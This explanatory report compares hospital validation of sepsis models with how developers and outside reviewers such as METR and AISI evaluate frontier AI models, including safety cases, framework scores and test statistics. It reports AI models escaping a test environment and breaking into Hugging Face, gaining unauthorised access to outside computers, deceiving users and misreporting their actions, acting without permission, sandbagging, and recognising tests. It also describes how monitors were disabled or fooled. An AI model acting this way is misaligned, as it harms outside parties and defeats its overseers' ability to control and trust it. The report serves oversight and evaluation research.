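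Internal use provides evidence from real work. After a safety review, OpenAI lets staff use a new model outside its isolated research systems, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The company monitors all such use of its frontier models and reviews the resulting alerts before a public release.

A hospital's closest equivalent to internal use is a pilot on its own wards. The model does real tasks and, unlike in a silent evaluation, its mistakes can cause harm. The users also differ from the public. OpenAI's staff are unlikely to ask for help with a bioweapon or spend a week trying to defeat a filter, so months of trouble-free internal use are weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

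Monitoring also needs testing. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that follows a model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. To test it, the company replayed a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity.

This is a sensible first test, but OpenAI already knew about these failures when it evaluated the safeguards. They could perform much worse against a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had seen before. A hospital has the same problem if it tests a sepsis model on the patients it used for retraining.

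In July 2026, an unreleased research model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI has since made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing.

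On September 20, another research model used a faulty network setting to send a question to an outside chatbot during training. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training job. The company now has a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

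The 35 seconds covers only carrying out the order. If staff had spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do, a faster switch would have made little difference. OpenAI has also set jobs to stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which should help more with this problem.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case connects all these results to a conclusion, so that a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim. Frontier safety cases typically use up to three arguments, according to Stelling and colleagues:

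| Argument | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause the harm | Dangerous-capability tests |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it | Safeguard tests and monitoring |
| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt the harm | Alignment tests and internal use |

The safety case for a model that is good at finding security flaws might begin with the claim that releasing it will not lead to a serious cyberattack. To support this, the developer could argue that filters stop nearly all criminals from using the skill, that staff will quickly find and ban anyone who gets through, and that the model will not attack anyone without being told to. Each claim needs its own evidence, which makes gaps easy to see. For example, the developer may have tested the filters thoroughly but never measured how long it takes to ban an account.

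The inability argument is the simplest, and it is the first to fail as models improve. After OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cyber capability, it could not use the argument for that capability and had to rely on control and alignment.

The published plans are also weakest on control and alignment, the areas where developers will most need evidence. In the 2025 assessment, no company showed that its safeguards would be enough to meet its own thresholds. The median score for processes meant to show that a model will stay under control was 6%.

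OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour. They concern training, so a developer would need further arguments about outside users before releasing a model.

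OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safety cases and a review at each stage of a model's life. The model moves from isolated research systems to staff use and then to public release. Before each move, the review covers both the model and its safeguards, because the main protection changes. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff or the public have access, it relies more on the model's alignment and on filters. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them.

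This tells the public which questions OpenAI asks and in what order. To judge the answers, outsiders would need to see completed reviews, including which results would have stopped a model from moving on, and to know how often a review had stopped one.

Even a complete safety case for an AI model would be less certain than one for an aircraft. OpenAI concedes that each level of AI capability brings new kinds of complexity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Developers can use a safety case to organise weak evidence and find its gaps, but doing so does not make the tests more accurate.

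### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

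This is good evidence that alignment tests can change a release decision. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI was days or weeks from launching it, so the company presumably lost a lot by cancelling. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, which made it riskier to release a model that might misbehave. Like the single refusal at UW Health, this one case does not show how strict a panel usually is.

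It is also unclear how bad the results were. If the previous model had misreported its actions in 2% of test tasks, for example, a rate of either 3% or 20% in the new one would be a regression, but the two would call for very different responses. Outsiders cannot check the result against a published limit, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no numerical pass mark for honesty or for staying within an authorised task, and OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

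It is also unclear from Jain's explanation whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended cancelling the launch, or whether the board's committee saw the results. The decision may have depended heavily on the judgement of a few executives. In this case they used their discretion to be more cautious than the written thresholds required, but the same discretion could let them release a model against the advisers' recommendation.

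### What a system card makes public

When OpenAI launches a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. A cancelled launch does not prompt a system card. The public may therefore learn more about models a developer considers safe enough to release than about those it rejects, much as medical journals contain more successful trials than failed ones.

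Stelling and colleagues note that, for major releases, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its tests, its capability results in each risk area it tracks, its reasons for releasing the model, and any other decisive information. Readers can use these to check whether the company tested for a particular danger and what it concluded.

A system card is a summary the developer writes after deciding to release the model. The developer keeps internal the Safety Advisory Group's reports and recommendation, any disagreement within the group, and most records of how the model behaved with staff. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how testers got past a filter could help attackers. But it also hides how many attempts a successful attack took, which a developer could often publish safely.

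OpenAI has a separate policy for disclosing incidents, which lets any employee propose one for publication. If staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, 日本時事新聞 reports. This group also advises on releases.

Other developers had promised less. Google DeepMind, for example, did not commit to publishing system cards in its 2025 framework. Companies can publish more or less than they promise. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as a company that published less, because it released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share its evaluation results.

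### Twelve frameworks compared

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something. Risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance counted equally towards the total.

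| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% |
| Risk committee on the board | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic came first because of its governance score. OpenAI would lead if only the other three areas counted, with an average of 33% to Anthropic's 29%. A company that matched the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting each other's promises.

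The researchers reported board-level risk oversight at only three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company whose framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee. Including Anthropic is slightly generous, because its board received reports but had no risk committee. Stelling and colleagues concluded that in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, without enough challenge from the board.

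Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for having a defined procedure for release decisions, which made it the strongest part of their decision-making. But under a clearly defined procedure, the chief executive can still be the one who decides and be free to ignore everyone else. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group but only 50% for having someone who can challenge management, partly because its leadership can act without the group.

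None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and all scored zero on this. OpenAI has since set out publication and dispute procedures for the outside assessors it announced in November 2026.

The scores measure what companies had promised in public, and are little evidence of how well they kept those promises. A badly designed process could get full marks if the company described it clearly. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic came first with version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced, and the current version might not rank first.

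### What the law requires developers to document

California has legally required some of this documentation since January 1, 2026, when SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that also covers models they use only internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessment of these risks and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are exempt from public-records requests.

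The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. A developer can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a model report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. The public generally gets only a summary, so European officials can see more of the reasoning behind a release than outside researchers.

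OpenAI uses one document, its Safety and Security Model Report, for both sets of rules. For models under the EU rules, the company will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident or further training, has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It sees no need for an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception could apply often, since OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

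Anthropic also has a separate document for legal purposes, its *Frontier Compliance Framework* from December 2025. Having two documents lets a company promise more than the law requires without necessarily making the extra promises enforceable. It also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which rules would decide a particular case.

California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what would count as failing to follow a framework. A developer that says it "may consider" pausing training is harder to penalize than one that promises to pause under defined conditions, so the penalty could encourage vague frameworks unless regulators also insist on specific ones. Neither law requires a regulator to approve a model before its release, so the developer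 makes that decision.

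## What outside reviewers found when they checked frontier developers' evidence

Since no regulator has to approve a frontier model before its release, outside reviewers are the main check on a developer's evidence. Some work from published documents, while others see whatever the developer agrees to show them. Their reviews are the closest thing to external validation for frontier models, but most involve much less testing. The Michigan researchers compared the sepsis model's scores with their own patients' outcomes, whereas frontier reviewers mostly read the developer's argument and data and judge whether the data support the argument. They can spot a bad inference this way, but would find it hard to spot an incorrect test result.

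### DeepMind's scheming safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for the claim that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. A model schemes if it pursues hidden aims while appearing to do what its developers want. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London.

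Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but they otherwise relied on published material. They checked the logic of each step, looked for counterexamples, worked out for themselves how a model might cause harm, and wrote three arguments against the case. The steps they list do not include rerunning DeepMind's tests, although these were public.

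DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (skill at getting around oversight unnoticed) and basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett and colleagues had some objections to the form of the argument but more serious doubts about its premises.

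To support the first premise, DeepMind compared the model with its employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. DeepMind described its support as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy.

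They also offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got through the ordinary checks without any need for stealth.

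The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both cases were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could find such a change and get it approved. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

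The second premise rests on tests of the model. The reviewers judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They judged that the same results gave only weak support to the claim that matters for safety, that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause harm in real use.

To reach these grades, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. As an invented example, suppose that a model without stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time. A model with stealth might still fail 50% of the time, because the tests are too narrow or because it underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). A reviewer who began at even odds and then saw the model fail should be 66% confident that it lacks stealth (0.95 ÷ 1.45). If a stealthy model would fail only 5% of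 the time, the reviewer should be 95% confident. Barrett and colleagues gave no numbers of their own because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped, but they noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

The safety case was also vague about what it covered. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, which could make it more capable. It applied the case to "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's staff or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not explain what would make the case expire, even though developers want models to have more situational awareness because this makes them more useful.

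The reviewers also read DeepMind's safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only exploratory research. This affects how much weight the criticisms deserve, because Barrett and colleagues applied the standards they would expect for a deployment decision with very high stakes. Leaving out a full analysis of hazards is a serious omission if executives relied on the case, but it matters much less if DeepMind's researchers were only trying out a method.

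The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, which helps counter a developer's bias towards its own argument but does not produce a balanced estimate of the risk. They also used a method that Bloomfield helped develop, so their complaints that DeepMind did not follow the method's format deserve less weight than their complaints about missing definitions and evidence. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and attributed the argument's gaps to the state of the field.

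### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and usually saw more than the public did. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also used its own earlier measurements of the model in addition to Anthropic's tests.

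In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the evidence. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model did too well on Anthropic's tests for them to be informative. METR criticised the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

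The sample was a bigger problem than the miscount, which was minor. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had answered "no", up to 17% of its staff could still have disagreed with them.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

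METR reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's next report, from August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from misalignment.

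Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

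That last doubt makes the agreement much less reassuring. If Anthropic's methods might have produced a "low" rating for a more dangerous model too, the rating is weak evidence that this one was safe. The agreement also gives little reassurance about future models, since Anthropic is trying to make them more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes and did not alter any conclusion. The review was fairly light, however, and relied on the report alone, so METR did not check the underlying data.

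Anthropic gave METR much more information for two reviews published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from the models Anthropic had in July. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

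Readers cannot fully check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

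Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, because helping competitors build powerful models faster could itself increase the risk. However, METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A trustworthy summary might be enough if the evidence were clear, but conclusions from ambiguous evidence depend on the reviewer's judgement, which outsiders can't assess without seeing the evidence.

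Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued for this kind of openness in September. Cotra works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants them to be able to judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. She also thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims, because most are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She thinks reviewers should spend more of their time producing new evidence.

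### What reviewers learn by testing

One METR researcher did produce new evidence, by spending weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour, as METR (2026) told its supporters in June. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

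This conclusion assumes that a model has to write out its plans and that a monitor can understand them. Both assumptions may become less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. METR's finding may therefore be a poor guide to later models, even if it was right in June.

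Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident.

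*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. This search was far more thorough than the first, but Anthropic relied on one of its own models to find misbehaviour by its models. An outside team such as METR would probably need similar help, because one person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million records would need about 77 years of full-time work.

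### Why a test result may not carry over to use

A frontier model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a sepsis model gives the same score to the same patient data whether or not anyone is testing it. The ability to recognise a test is known as evaluation awareness. OpenAI's November system card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

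Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks that it takes to be real and in 1% of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is:

(0.80 × 1%) + (0.20 × 5%) = 1.8%

If the next version recognises 95% of tests but otherwise behaves the same way, the measured rate falls by a third, to 1.2%. A review panel that saw only the two measured rates would think that alignment had improved, although the new version still misbehaves in 5% of real tasks.

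Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. They therefore cannot assume that a test without such signs shows how the model behaves in real use. Similarly, as Cotra points out, a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Both problems also affect reviewers who read the developer's results without running new tests.

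The model people test may also differ from the one the public gets. The fourth incident Anthropic found involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and in all four, the models ran without the cyberattack safeguards that the released versions have. This is standard in cybersecurity tests and makes sense for finding out what a model can do. But these tests don't measure how often the safeguards would have stopped the model. Ziosi and colleagues add that a frontier model's abilities depend on its prompts, the tools it can use and the other systems connected to it. A customer who gives a model better tools than the testers did may get a more capable system than the one they tested.

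Safeguards can also be missing from some real use. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 these filters did not cover some use by contractors, totaling 133 million chats. Even good test results for the filters would not have been evidence that those chats were safe.

### Government testers

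Government testers come closest to external validation because they run the models themselves. AISI, which has no product to sell, can give models from different developers the same tests and look for trends across them, as it did with monitoring. Outside researchers usually cannot do this before release because the developer has not made the model available.

AISI's tests can reveal misbehaviour as well as ability. In one cybersecurity test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, and AISI made the incident public on August 4, 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this incident and the three Anthropic had found in July partly to weak operational security, and also to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness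 to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, but AISI's report gave outsiders a concrete case that did not come from the developer.

The incident also shows that realistic tests can be dangerous. A test without internet access is safer but less like real use, and a model may recognise it as a test more easily. AISI's results have some of the same limits as a developer's, because the models it tests can also recognise that they are being tested and may run without their usual safeguards.

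### Access, independence and power

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

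| | Main access | Ran the model or safeguards itself | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, on DeepMind | Published documents | No | Could comment on a draft |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, on Anthropic | Internal version of one report | No | Could veto or redact |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Internal tools and records | Has the access to do so | Can require some redactions |
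| AISI | Models before release | Yes | Terms not stated in its public reports cited here |

More access does not guarantee a better review. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. A reviewer with access to everything may depend more on the developer's goodwill than one who works from public documents.

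Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes what the company considers independence. For example, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR is a nonprofit that accepts donations, and AISI is part of the British government, so neither has to sell a model to keep operating. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

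Reviewers can also have conflicts of interest that aren't financial. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

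METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to developers. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, found a counting error and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. But it also agreed in May, October and November that the risk was low or very low. It may have agreed because the risk was low, or because its staff share assumptions with the people they were reviewing. Cotra argues that publishing the evidence would help outsiders tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Anthropic's redactions therefore make both METR's conclusions and its independence harder to judge.

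Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The two have similar access, but a bank supervisor represents an agency that can order the bank to change. METR can publish criticism, which may embarrass Anthropic or worry its customers, but it cannot order the company to delay a model. Anthropic and other developers have promised to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but that pledge does not give evaluators a veto.

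Many of the reviews also came too late to affect a release. METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 appeared after Anthropic released the model, and Barrett and colleagues finished about ten months after DeepMind published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and AISI also tests models at that stage. Developers can use the findings from these earlier tests to improve or postpone a model, but they decide whether to do so.

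One round of thorough review took Barrett and colleagues about four person-months, so six people working full-time could do it in about three weeks. They would need a finished safety case at least three weeks before the planned release, and earlier if the developer had to answer objections. A developer that plans releases only about a month apart, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026, would have little time for a second round.

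## What evidence approval of a frontier model should require

Extra time would help outside reviewers only if the developer also gave them good evidence. The hospital record suggests six requirements for that evidence:

1. Someone without a stake in the release produces or checks it.
2. It comes from tests of the exact version and setup that the developer will release.
3. The panel sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results.
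4. The developer discloses failed tests and anything it excluded.
5. The approval states the conditions under which it lapses.
6. Someone monitors the model after release and has the power to withdraw it.

All six requirements make sense for a sepsis model. They are harder to apply to a frontier model, and a developer that met them all would still leave more doubt about its model than a hospital that did the same.

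### Where the hospital comparison breaks down

Mass General Brigham's silent test of a sepsis model included 5,832 cases in 24 weeks, so researchers could count how many the model caught. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI. Ziosi and colleagues note, for example, that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control. A panel reviewing a frontier model therefore has to rely on expert judgement and on tests of abilities that might lead to harm.

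A sepsis model also does one job for a known group of patients, who do not try to mislead it. A frontier model's users can ask it for almost anything, and some want it to fail. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

A frontier model may detect a test and behave better during it. The people who decide whether to release it usually work for the developer. Hospital executives can also put pressure on their committees, but a hospital usually buys the model rather than selling it.

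Each of these differences makes a clean test result weaker evidence for a frontier model than for a hospital one.

### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 3,000 independent test tasks to see whether it will delete files without permission, and it never does. By the same arithmetic as for Pieces Technologies' error rate, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but cannot rule out any lower rate.

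A failure rate of up to about one in a thousand may not be low enough. As *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out, the expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, 3,000 tests without an unwanted deletion are compatible with up to about 1,000 unwanted deletions a day. To exclude rates above one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without one.

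The limit of 1 in 1,000 also assumes that the tests are independent and that the model treats them like real work. If not, the same 3,000 tests can prove much less:

| What happened in the 3,000 tests | Highest failure rate they leave plausible |
|---|---|
| No failures, in independent and realistic tests | 1 in 1,000 |
| One failure, in independent and realistic tests | About 1 in 630 |
| No failures, but the model recognised 80% of the tests and would never fail one it recognised | 1 in 200 |
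| No failures, but the tests were 300 tasks reworded ten times, and rewording never changes the result | 1 in 100 |

The test results also apply only to conditions like those the developer tested. If 10% of real use differs, for example because some customers run the agent for days instead of minutes, the tests alone cannot rule out an overall failure rate of about 10%. The agent probably would not fail in every one of those longer sessions, but the panel would need other evidence to say so.

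Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change a panel's mind. Suppose the panel thinks a model is equally likely to produce a certain harm once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, should lower the panel's confidence in the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. A clean result on 3,000 prompts should lower it to 18%. Small tests work much better for common harms, since 299 clean prompts are enough to exclude a rate of 1 in 100. Kaur checked eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

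Better tests can help more than additional ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign elicits the harm from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. To learn those two percentages, testers would have to try their methods on models whose abilities they already knew.

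All of this concerns failures the testers had thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) deals with kinds of failure nobody has seen yet. It builds on a method for estimating the chance that the next animal someone sees will belong to a species not seen before. If six kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 3,000 tests, the chance that the next use will reveal a new kind is roughly 6 in 3,000, or 0.2%.

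Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and this limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. The developer chooses a threshold in advance and tests until the limit falls below it. This is a good rule for deciding when to stop, but it doesn't account for how bad the unseen failures would be, so a developer could stop at 0.1% without having seen the most serious one.

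### Independent checks of the exact product

No one showed how little warning Epic's sepsis model gave until outside researchers tested it on different patients, using a different definition of sepsis. This is the best argument from hospitals' experience for independent checks.

Hospitals can run such checks on their own records, but outside evaluators of a frontier model depend on the developer for access. Ziosi and colleagues cite research finding that many early "external" audits were only partly external. The developer chose and paid the assessors, set the scope, and in some cases could block publication. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that assessors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks. A reasonable minimum would be for evaluators to rerun a random sample of the developer's tests, add their own, and publish their conclusions without needing the developer's permission.

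Hospital experience also supports testing the exact version. The two versions of Epic's sepsis model give different scores to the same patients, so a threshold chosen for one is useless for the other. For a frontier model, the "version" also includes its instructions, tools, memory and safeguards, and customers can add tools that the developer has never seen. Nobody can test every combination, but the developer can test the most powerful setup it intends to sell, with all the safeguards on and then with them off, to find out how much difference they make. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers also get a written description of the system and where people will use it.

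Fixing a problem also creates a new version of the model. A strict panel would want every test rerun, which could make developers reluctant to fix small problems late. Rerunning the failed tests and a large random sample of the others would be a sensible compromise for minor fixes.

### Pass marks and failed tests

If a panel sees the results first, it can usually find a standard that they meet. At Michigan, for instance, the second Epic model looked good by AUROC but poor by PPV. Kaur describes how drug regulators once treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, they came to require preregistered trials large enough to detect harm.

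A hospital can choose a pass mark by comparing missed cases with false alarms, but for a catastrophe, somebody has to decide how small a chance is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues note that the regulator decides this in American aviation, but frontier developers set their own limits. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

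*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of requiring that an AI system have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 30 million years of use without such an event to confirm this from experience. A panel can use such a limit to decide how strong the argument for release must be, but no test can show that a model meets it.

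Panels can set pass marks in advance for behaviour that tests measure, such as deleting files without permission. They should keep some of the test tasks secret so that a developer can't train its model on them.

Fixed pass marks mean little if the developer can hide its failures. Suppose the coding agent deletes files without permission in 1 in 1,000 tasks. It has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If the developer runs that many tests on each of ten successive versions, and none of its changes affects the failure rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one version will pass every test. A panel that saw only that result would think the developer had solved the problem.

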